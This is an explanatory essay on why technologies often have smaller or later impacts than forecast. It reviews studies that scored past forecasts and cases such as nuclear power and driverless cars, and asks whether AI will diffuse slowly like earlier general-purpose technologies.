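# Why technologies often have smaller impacts than forecasters predicted, and whether AI is an exception

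## What does it mean for a technology to fall short of its forecast?

Technology forecasting tries to predict what new machines and methods will do, when they will arrive and how much difference they will make. A common view is that forecasters expect too much, too soon. The technology often works, but ten or twenty years later the economy and daily life have changed less than its promoters expected.

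That view now matters most for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who build AI expect it to transform work and economic growth within a few years, while many sceptics expect it to follow the same pattern as earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a widely discussed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic effects to take decades. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is normal in this sense as the fundamental question in the debate.

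Governments have to act on some answer to whether AI will fall short of its forecasts, as many technologies have. If AI's effects arrive over decades, schools, courts and employers can adjust as they go, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against a feared superintelligence would then make matters worse. If AI breaks the pattern, there may be only a few years to adjust. People who expect a break often point to AI agents (agentic AI), which pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction.

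### Four kinds of forecast

Whether a technology fell short depends on what the forecaster was forecasting, and there are at least four possibilities.

A capability forecast predicts what a device will be able to do. In 1791 the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", and would carry chariots through the air. This was a fairly accurate capability forecast, although Matt Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* quotes the verse as hyperbole. Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, but steam never became a practical way to fly.

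A timing forecast predicts when a technology will gain a capability. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). A computer did beat the champion in 1997, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). Simon correctly predicted the capability, but it arrived about thirty years later than he forecast.

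A use forecast predicts how many people or firms will adopt a technology and how heavily they will use it. British policymakers set out to sequence 100,000 human genomes by 2017. Some people interviewed for *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* thought this target far too optimistic, given the obstacles to bringing sequencing into ordinary clinics. Others thought it useful because it pushed everyone to clear those obstacles. Many use forecasts are likewise partly predictions and partly plans, which makes them hard to score.

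An impact forecast is a prediction of how much a technology will change output, work or daily life. Such forecasts can be too low or too high. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine, and Ridley cites this as a forecast that was much too low. Brooks, by contrast, ridiculed a forecast in a 2017 news story that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from one million to 50,000 within ten to twenty years. He objected that no robots were doing those jobs yet and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. The story's impact forecast depended on an unstated capability forecast and an unstated use forecast.

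A technology can beat its capability forecast and still miss its impact forecast, and human genome sequencing is a clear example. In March 2000, the *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) described the work as "progressing ahead of schedule". The cost of sequencing a genome then fell from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. The NHGRI, the American government institute that collects the figures, compares them with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double about every two years. If the cost of sequencing had halved every two years, a genome would still have cost about $66,000 in 2022.

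The forecast of impact fared less well. In June 2000 Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2000). At the same event, Blair ranked it above the discovery of antibiotics (*The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, 2025). Ten years later Francis Collins, who had stood beside Clinton at the announcement, concluded that the revolution had not yet arrived, though he could point to a few powerful cancer drugs and to predictive tests for a dozen conditions. *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians* (2019), which reports Collins's conclusion, still described the effects on health care as "modest" almost two decades after the announcement.

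Strictly speaking, Clinton's forecast has not failed, because it had no date and he expected the next generation to feel the effects more than his own. Impact forecasts are often so vague that, even when they seem late, one can rarely call them wrong.

A small example from AI is a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would look like in each year up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects were wrong even in direction. They disagree with Kokotajlo in the wider debate, but they report that he conceded this point.

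Capability questions are also easier to score, which gives forecasters a practical reason to prefer them. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depended on performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam performance is not even enough to predict whether AI will replace professional workers. A forecaster could do very well on questions like this without ever having made a forecast about impact.

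### From invention to impact

A new method can work without changing the economy, because several stages separate the two and different people do the work at each one. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is making products and applications from them. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may also require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

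A legal example in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages. Building a new large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on large amounts of text to produce text) is invention. Building a legal research tool with the model is innovation. Widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Impact comes only after that, when clients pay less or lawyers do work they could not do before.

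A technology can fall short at any of these points. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records but is useless before anyone has made a diagnosis.

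In other cases the method works, but its makers have misjudged what people want from it. The economist Shane Greenstein gives an example in *Amara's Law* (2026), on the blog Digitopoly. The company VideaHealth sold dentists an image-recognition system that finds cavities in X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they were enthusiastic about the coloured overlay, because they could show it to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this from them and changed its design. Users thus send makers back to earlier stages to rebuild the product, and each round takes time.

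Even wide adoption can mean little impact, and a short calculation shows how. In August 2024, by one survey's count, 40% of American adults used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material. Most of them used it seldom, so it figured in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give the corresponding rise in output per hour as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to a gain of a quarter in each hour of use:

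$$\text{rise in output per hour} \approx \text{share of hours with AI} \times \text{gain in each such hour}$$

The survey is more than two years old, a long time in AI, but the same multiplication applies to newer figures. A headline about the number of users leaves out both terms on the right side of the equation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that impact will be gradual however fast invention goes, because the limits on the later stages lie outside the technology. In their later guide, they say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This is consistent with their argument, but it means that only evidence about use and output, not test scores, can count against them.

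### Amara's law

Amara's law, the best-known saying about technology forecasts, is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California.

Nobody seems to have found the text in which Amara first wrote it. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Ridley that Amara had expressed the idea long before they met, probably in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Amara thought of it as an observation. He did not name the law and was uncomfortable when others named it after him. Saffo added that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and that the sociologist Everett Rogers was writing about the same lag in the early 1960s. People often credit the saying to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. WIST (2023), a collection of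 quotations, records a version Bill Gates published in 1996, in which people expect too much of the next two years and too little of the next ten.

Brooks illustrates the law with GPS. The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its forces could deliver munitions precisely. The programme was nearly cancelled repeatedly in the 1980s, and the forces first used it operationally for that purpose only in 1991, in the Gulf War. Today GPS helps to synchronise the American electricity grid, guides airliners and determines which seed farm machinery plants in each part of a field, all uses that its first engineers had not imagined.

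Greenstein attributes both halves of the law to the same habit of looking at the technology and ignoring the economic system it enters. In the short run, technologists overlook sources of friction such as procurement rules, compatibility checks, training, and staff who like their routines. In the long run, they overlook how the consequences compound once people have reduced that friction. In digital music, for example, MP3 compression worked and the file-sharing service Napster proved that people wanted music in this form, but there were no licences and no viable way to pay. During the file-sharing lawsuits, one could reasonably have concluded that digital music was overhyped. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised how the industry makes, distributes and sells music.

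On this account the early shortfall is a delay. That is a different claim from the one that technologies have smaller impacts than forecasters predicted and go on having smaller impacts. Let $F(t)$ be the impact that forecasters expected $t$ years after a technology's launch, and $A(t)$ the actual impact. Under Amara's law there is a crossover year $T$:

$$A(t) < F(t) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad A(t) > F(t) \ \text{ for } t > T$$

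If impacts are permanently smaller than forecast, $A(t) < F(t)$ at every $t$. Before the crossover year $T$, however, the same data also fit the claim that impacts are only delayed. Ten years of falling short therefore don't show whether a technology will eventually overtake its forecast, as GPS did, or never will.

The law does not specify $T$. Ridley guesses that expectations turn out about right after fifteen years, but Ridley's own examples are hard to fit to one number. Inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and electric motors by 1885, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. People also tend to illustrate the law with technologies that eventually succeeded, such as GPS, the internet and electricity, and seldom with ones that never recovered from early disappointment. The law therefore offers no assurance that a technology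 with a slow start will recover.

The distinction also divides the people called AI sceptics. Some think AI's effects will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will be profound but slow, and remark that this counts as scepticism only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble".

### General-purpose technologies, productivity and base rates

When Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity, they are using an economists' category. A general-purpose technology, by the criteria that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995, has three characteristics:

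- It is pervasive, spreading to most sectors of the economy.
- It keeps improving, and so keeps getting cheaper for its users.
- It prompts further innovation, making it easier to invent new products and processes.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples, along with the factory system, which is a way of organising work rather than a device. The third criterion connects the category to the stages above, because much of the benefit comes from things other people have yet to invent. Belonging to the category does not determine how large a technology's impact will be. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau judged the eras of electricity and information technology to be similar, whereas Robert Gordon had argued in 2000 that information technology fell short of electricity and would do less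 good.

Disputes of that kind usually turn on total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the standard textbook form, output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, labour $L$ and a term $A$ for everything else:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about one third. Economists cannot observe $A$ directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the parts that growth in capital and labour account for, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of output growth and labour for about 0.67, and total factor productivity has grown by about 1.3%.

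This remainder is the usual, rough measure of technology's contribution to growth. It also includes better management, measurement error and anything else left after the subtraction, and it covers only output that statisticians count. A runner whose watch now records which side of the street she ran on has gained something from GPS, but very little of that gain will appear in the national accounts. A technology can therefore fall short on measured output and still have changed daily life a good deal.

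A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, such as earlier technologies when forecasting a new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether most firms will use AI agents within ten years, and finds twenty earlier business technologies, five of which spread that fast. The twenty are the reference class, and the base rate is 25%. If the forecaster had counted only software that runs on computers firms already own, the base rate might have been much higher. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, computers and the internet as their reference class, and say that in all three the loop between new applications and wider use took several decades. But three cases is a small class, and it includes only technologies that succeeded.

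## Do technology forecasts err on the high side?

Several researchers have collected and scored large numbers of old forecasts, including forecasts of things that never arrived, because a handful of success stories cannot show how forecasts usually turn out. Most of the forecasts failed. That alone doesn't show that forecasters expect too much, because forecasts can fail by being far too high, as they were for nuclear power, or far too low, as they were for mobile phones.

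The evidence is mixed on whether technology forecasts err on the high side. Inventions on forecasters' lists appear much less often than the forecasters expected. But predicted events that do happen are about as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of the size of a technology's impact, although the usual complaint about forecasters is about size.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

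In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from industry and academia rate the forecasts. As Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each judge scored each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower.

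About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and pervasive business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is a poor score depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. On this reading, they expected about twice as many innovations as arrived.

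That is a large error on the high side, though the evidence for it has weaknesses. Many of the entries were vague, and the judges differed greatly in how many they accepted. Nobody had polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were to make. Kahn and Wiener also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but a set of predictions.

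A list of this kind can also be wrong in only one direction, because it names things expected to happen and every error is something that did not happen in time. An important invention that Kahn and Wiener left out does not count against them. A researcher who scored only such lists would therefore never catch a forecaster expecting too little.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field, including health, aerospace, defence and transport. Albright's explanation is that the capability and cost of computing and communications equipment were already following steady trends in 1967, which forecasters could extend. However, the judges scored only whether an innovation had arrived, not how much computers had helped the businesses that bought them.

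### Early or late?

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger test, which also covered dates, from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) draws on forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations population projections, NASA studies and *The Limits to Growth*. The final analysis covered 423 forecasts, fewer than a third of them about technology. The rest concerned population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment.

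A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted year, and "close enough" meant within 30% of the forecast's length:

$$|\text{actual year} - \text{forecast year}| \le 0.3 \times \text{length of forecast in years}$$

A forecast made in 1990 that something would happen in 2000 has a length of ten years, so its margin is three years, and it succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003. It fails if the event comes in 2004, which means the forecaster was too optimistic, but also if it comes in 1996, which means the forecaster was too pessimistic. A success rate under this rule therefore doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

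The rule also gives long forecasts much more room for error. A forecast made in 1970 for 2000 has a margin of nine years, so it succeeds if the event happens anywhere from 1991 to 2009. This affects one of the study's more surprising results, that accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 37% for those of more than twenty years. By Mullins's own benchmark, however, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time on a ten-year forecast and 32% of the time on a thirty-year one. Ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than chance, while thirty-year forecasts may have done only slightly better.

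About a third of all the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy, the lowest of the six subjects. Economic forecasts are the closest to forecasts of impact, so their low success rate is evidence that impact is harder to predict than invention. The evidence is weak, because more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a method that did poorly across the whole sample.

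To look for optimism, Mullins subtracted the forecast year from the actual year, so a positive error means that the event came later than predicted. The errors fell about evenly on both sides of zero. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were on average about seven months too early, and those from models were a little over a year too late. An earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), also found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. That study used 300 forecasts, all about technology. Mullins was one of its authors and reused its statistical tests, so Mullins's result is weaker confirmation than one from an unconnected team would be.

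Mullins's finding is seriously limited because a date error can be measured only if the event has happened. The calculation included 236 forecasts and left out the other 187. For example, suppose forecasters expected ten machines in 2000, but three arrived in 1995, three arrived in 2005, and four still do not exist. The average error of the six that arrived is zero, so a study of dates would find no bias, even though seven of the ten forecasts were too optimistic.

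Something like this seems to have happened with the study's expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from a 1964 RAND Corporation survey. The experts look pessimistic because the events that did occur came about six years sooner, on average, than forecast, but that average includes only 19 of their 61 forecasts.

Not all of the 187 missing forecasts were too high. Some predicted that a situation would stay as it was, and it changed. Some "early" events are also doubtful. The RAND experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942, and Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. Mullins removed twelve forecasts with extreme date errors before the main analysis, and in five of those the event had already happened when the forecaster predicted it. So the balance between early and late applies to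 events that happened, as far as researchers could date them, and not to everything forecasters predicted.

### Surveys of specialists

Studies of large surveys that ask specialists when particular advances will arrive have found marked optimism in the answers. Governments often commission such surveys to guide research spending. Brandes found this optimism in the expert estimates in the British government's foresight programme, and the economist Gunther Tichy found it in German and Austrian surveys.

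The choice of forecasters probably explains part of their disagreement with Mullins. Only 14% of the forecasts Mullins checked came from expert panels. Most came from models, scenarios and trend lines, many of them in documents from international organisations. A materials scientist who predicts when a new material will be ready may have spent a career on it, while a statistician projecting the world's urban population has little personal stake in the answer.

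People outside a field, by contrast, can be too pessimistic about it. *Futurism's Track Record* gives one reader's impression, after tracking down many old predictions, that educated opinion at any given time greatly underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists, by this account, judge feasibility better but are often too optimistic about dates and show little ability to foresee social consequences. This impression is not based on a count, but if it is right, a study's findings on optimism will depend a good deal on whether it samples enthusiasts or informed people in general.

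### What counts as right

Success rates also depend on how strictly forecasts are judged. In 2001, a panel of medical researchers and clinicians predicted which breakthroughs would occur in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next twenty years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, reported that a second panel, in 2017, judged 15 of the 17 predictions "close to correct or directionally correct". That success rate is 88%, compared with about a third in Mullins's study. But "directionally correct" is a lenient standard for forecasts of impact, since a treatment that helped a tenth as many patients as predicted would still meet it. The first panel also failed to predict three breakthroughs that occurred.

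The same problem arises with well-known futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and had the firm Arb Research extract predictions from their non-fiction. The table covers predictions about events at least thirty years ahead. Its fifth column gives Karnofsky's score, which leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, and its last column gives the score if those cases count as failures.

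| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without ambiguous cases | Score with them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The stricter score is too harsh on predictions that nobody could have marked fairly, and the milder one doesn't penalize near misses. More than half of the predictions failed under either score, but Karnofsky still calls the record "fine" because many of them were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. Random guessing would almost never produce such a specific prediction. Past forecasters were often overconfident, but Karnofsky usefully distinguishes this from being unable to say anything worthwhile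 about the distant future.

Karnofsky's examples suggest that forecasts lean toward the high side, though he was not measuring this. The correct predictions were often the cautious ones. Asimov was right that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected huge factories powered by cheap fusion to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Karnofsky writes that many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would *not* be too exciting, and that some of Heinlein's were, in effect, that impossible things such as time travel would stay impossible.

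Mullins began with 761 forecasts that seemed precise enough to assess, but more than 300 went unassessed because the researchers ran out of time or evidence. Of those they did check, 41% needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in a much later decade if "wide" means billions of people than if it means thousands, so the assessor's interpretation can determine whether the event counts as early or late.

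These omissions are unlikely to be random. Researchers can check a forecast of a city's population or a solar cell's efficiency against data, but they have no agreed way to measure whether an invention has transformed daily life, so studies tend to leave out forecasts of that kind. The studies are therefore probably least likely to include the forecasts that people most often accuse of exaggeration.

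### Scoring the size of the impact

In 2001, and every year from 2003, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine, *Technology Review*, named ten emerging technologies that it said would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and on people's lives and jobs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) reports how large the markets for the 40 technologies named from 2001 to 2005 had become, in most cases by 2015.

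Four of the technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, electronic control of power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Seven more, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code", were so broad or vague that Funk could find no market to measure. When a definition was uncertain, Funk either chose the larger market or left the technology out, so undercounting does not explain the poor result.

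Funk also looked for technologies that the magazine had missed, and found eight that came to market after 2003 and had grown into markets of more than $10 billion by 2015. Smartphones had reached $400 billion, cloud computing $175 billion, internet-connected devices $130 billion and tablet computers $60 billion. Together the eight came to more than $800 billion. The editors had been far too hopeful about most of the technologies they chose, but they had also overlooked some of the largest new markets of the period. They were poor at picking winners, but that doesn't mean they overestimated what new technology as a whole would do.

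Sales are only a rough measure of impact. They leave out what users get for free, and they count a smartphone at its full price even if it replaced an older phone. The 2015 cut-off also excludes later impact. Natural language processing, which gets computers to handle ordinary language, was on the 2001 list and had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015, but has since produced large language models. Funk answers the objection that the cut-off is too early by saying that a forecast that takes more than ten or fifteen years to come true is of little use to people deciding what to fund. That is a reasonable standard for a magazine that wrote "soon", but it does not distinguish a late impact from a small one.

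A better-known picture of hopes and disappointments is the "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time from the technology research firm Gartner. Expectations climb to a peak after a technology first attracts attention, drop into a "trough of disillusionment", then rise gently to a plateau as the technology becomes productive. Each year Gartner places technologies along the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

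Gartner's hype cycle has a shape close to that of Amara's law and also leaves out technologies that never recover, although Gartner can mark an entry as likely to become obsolete before the plateau. Testing the curve would require following every technology that ever appeared on a chart, including those Gartner later dropped, and counting how many came into wide use within the time Gartner estimated. A single year's chart or a list of technologies that recovered is not enough to do this.

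### Why forecasters promise too much

Tichy argues that leading experts are optimistic because they are personally involved in their subject and underestimate the problems of realising and spreading a technology. Greenstein describes these same frictions, which a specialist can easily overlook because dealing with them is someone else's job. For example, a chemist who knows why a battery fails in the laboratory may not know how long a bus company takes to replace its fleet.

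Funk finds something similar in *Technology Review*'s picks. The magazine's editors consulted leading specialists, apparently mostly university researchers. Many of the picks, such as glycomics, metabolomics and T-rays, sound like research disciplines, whereas the successes the magazine missed were products that people could buy. Funk argues that academics tend to think technology comes from scientific discoveries, so they look for the next big thing in scientific journals. The magazine's four successful picks and the eight successes it missed depended instead on cheaper electronic components and a faster internet.

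This fits Albright's result for computing, and it suggests that forecasters should follow trends in cost and performance. But Funk developed the explanation after seeing which technologies had succeeded, and presents it as a hypothesis for others to test. Forecasters who follow trends can also be too optimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on accelerating progress in computing. Karnofsky reports that volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of his predictions about 2019, also made in 1999, 52% were false, not just weakly false, and the failures outnumbered the successes by almost three to one.

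Forecasters also have reasons to promise more than they expect. A research group that predicts a cure in ten years is more likely to attract money than one that predicts it in forty, and the grant will have been spent before anyone can check the prediction. Most of the long-range forecasting exercises that Open Philanthropy examined had weak or unclear incentives for accuracy, and many had no concrete plan for checking the forecasts. The people who made or paid for the forecasts did not check even the most prominent ones.

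Funk thinks companies forecast better because investors punish their mistakes, and cites Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Intel. All four are famous because their bets succeeded, so they are weak evidence about companies in general. A start-up seeking its first investors also has much the same reason to exaggerate as a laboratory seeking a grant.

Even if no forecaster were biased, the forecasts the public hears could still be too high, because bold predictions get more attention. Suppose 30% of firms will be using a new machine in ten years, and ten forecasters each try to predict that figure. Their errors are random and normally distributed, centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The ten forecasts will average about 30%, but the highest will be about 45% on average, because the largest of ten such errors tends to be about one and a half standard deviations above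 zero. If newspapers report only the highest forecast, their readers will see a prediction about one and a half times the true figure, and will conclude ten years later that experts exaggerate.

The same kind of selection distorts the debate over whether long-range forecasting works. Open Philanthropy observes that most claims about our ability to predict decades ahead rest on anecdotes. People who think it possible cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless cite a few that failed badly. Predictions of flying cars make a better story than United Nations projections of urban population, and they are cited far more often.

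## What happened to the forecasts for nuclear power, driverless cars, mobile phones and solar power?

Counting hits and misses shows how often forecasts fail, but particular cases make it easier to see why. Nuclear power and driverless cars fell far short of prominent forecasts, while mobile phones and solar power far exceeded them. These forecasts were mostly about how widely a technology would be used, not about its impact, but a technology that hardly anyone uses cannot have much impact.

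### Nuclear power

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt, so this meant roughly a thousand reactors. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) compares the forecast with the 99 gigawatts that existed in May 1994. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the country had 98 gigawatts in 2000, which is less than an eighth of the low end of the forecast.

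Earlier forecasters had expected much less. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* collects American forecasts of the country's nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 gigawatts. It rose to 95 in 1966 and 150 in 1970, then fell to 102 in 1974. Capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, so the 1962 forecast was too low and the 1970 forecast was nearly three times too high. Between those two forecasts, manufacturers had sold several plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs themselves. Utilities then ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973, which looked like strong evidence of demand, but they later cancelled many of the orders.

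The best-known nuclear forecast came in 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry have long maintained that he meant fusion, on which the Commission was doing secret research, and not fission, the splitting of atoms that powers today's reactors. Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no support for this in Strauss's papers. Wellock writes in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that when reporters asked Strauss about the phrase a few days later, in connection with "commercial power from atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the prediction. When Strauss discussed fusion publicly in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

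So Strauss almost certainly meant fission, but he had told his audience that he was speaking for himself, not the Commission. The power industry disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one Ohio utility called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Customers would still have to pay for the power station and the wires even if the fuel were free.

Construction was the larger problem. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates on average. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators imposed stricter safety rules, and some operators had to shut reactors down to make changes. Gielecki and Hewlett also cite rising operating costs, the unsolved problem of waste, and local opposition to new plants.

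Much of the error, though, came from overestimating total demand for electricity. Before the oil crisis of 1973, according to Goodman and Krymm, forecasters firmly expected electricity use in industrial countries to keep growing by 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7.5% a year, American use would have multiplied by about 7.6 between 1972 and 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. If the Commission assumed similar growth, slower demand alone made its forecast about three and a half times too high. The remaining factor of 2.4 to 4.4 comes from nuclear power's share of the market being smaller than forecast.

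Forecasters made this error even when they knew about the obstacles. In 1975 Goodman and Krymm discussed construction delays, financing, licensing and public acceptance at length, but still estimated that the world would have 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, when the actual figure was about 350. One reason is that higher oil prices had made nuclear fuel look cheap, and they had no good way to quantify the other constraints.

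In March 2026 the United States had 94 reactors with a capacity of 98.4 gigawatts, according to *U.S. nuclear industry* by the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The EIA projects 99 gigawatts in 2050. Although capacity is flat, operators have learned to keep reactors running more of the time. The average reactor produced 57% of its maximum possible output in 1987 and 91% in 2025. Demand from data centres has revived interest in nuclear power. *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), by the news agency AP, reports that the federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants. Their owners had closed them early, largely because their electricity was too expensive.

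### Driverless cars

Of the four technologies, driverless cars are the most like AI agents, because they choose and carry out their own actions. In March 2018 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, announced it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars. It expected the cars to enter service from 2020 and the whole fleet to be built within two years, and said they could make about a million trips on a typical day. At the end of 2022 Waymo's fleet still numbered in the hundreds.

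Other companies did worse. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in large-scale ride services by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company developing the system. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in part of Austin, Texas, with a small fleet and an employee in each car.

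Engineers usually blame the "long tail" of driving, the huge number of situations that are each very rare but common when taken together. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and that a car meets each kind once in ten million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every thousand miles. After a million miles of driving, a fleet will have met fewer than a tenth of the kinds, and will still meet a new one about every 1,100 miles. After ten million miles, more than a third will still be new to it.

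A car can therefore complete a demonstration of a few hundred miles perfectly when it is still far from ready to drive alone. Early success probably misled forecasters for this reason. Companies had solved ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all miles driven, but most of the problem remained.

Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving, because human drivers rarely kill anyone in a given mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much more in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per hundred million miles. If a driverless fleet has the same rate $r$, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a fatal accident is $e^{-rn}$. For that chance to be only 5%, the fleet must drive

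$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A driverless car company's fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before the company could say with 95% confidence that its cars had fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance, and a major change to the software would weaken the evidence already collected. Companies can learn faster from minor crashes, which are more common, but they then have to argue that fewer minor crashes will also mean fewer deaths.

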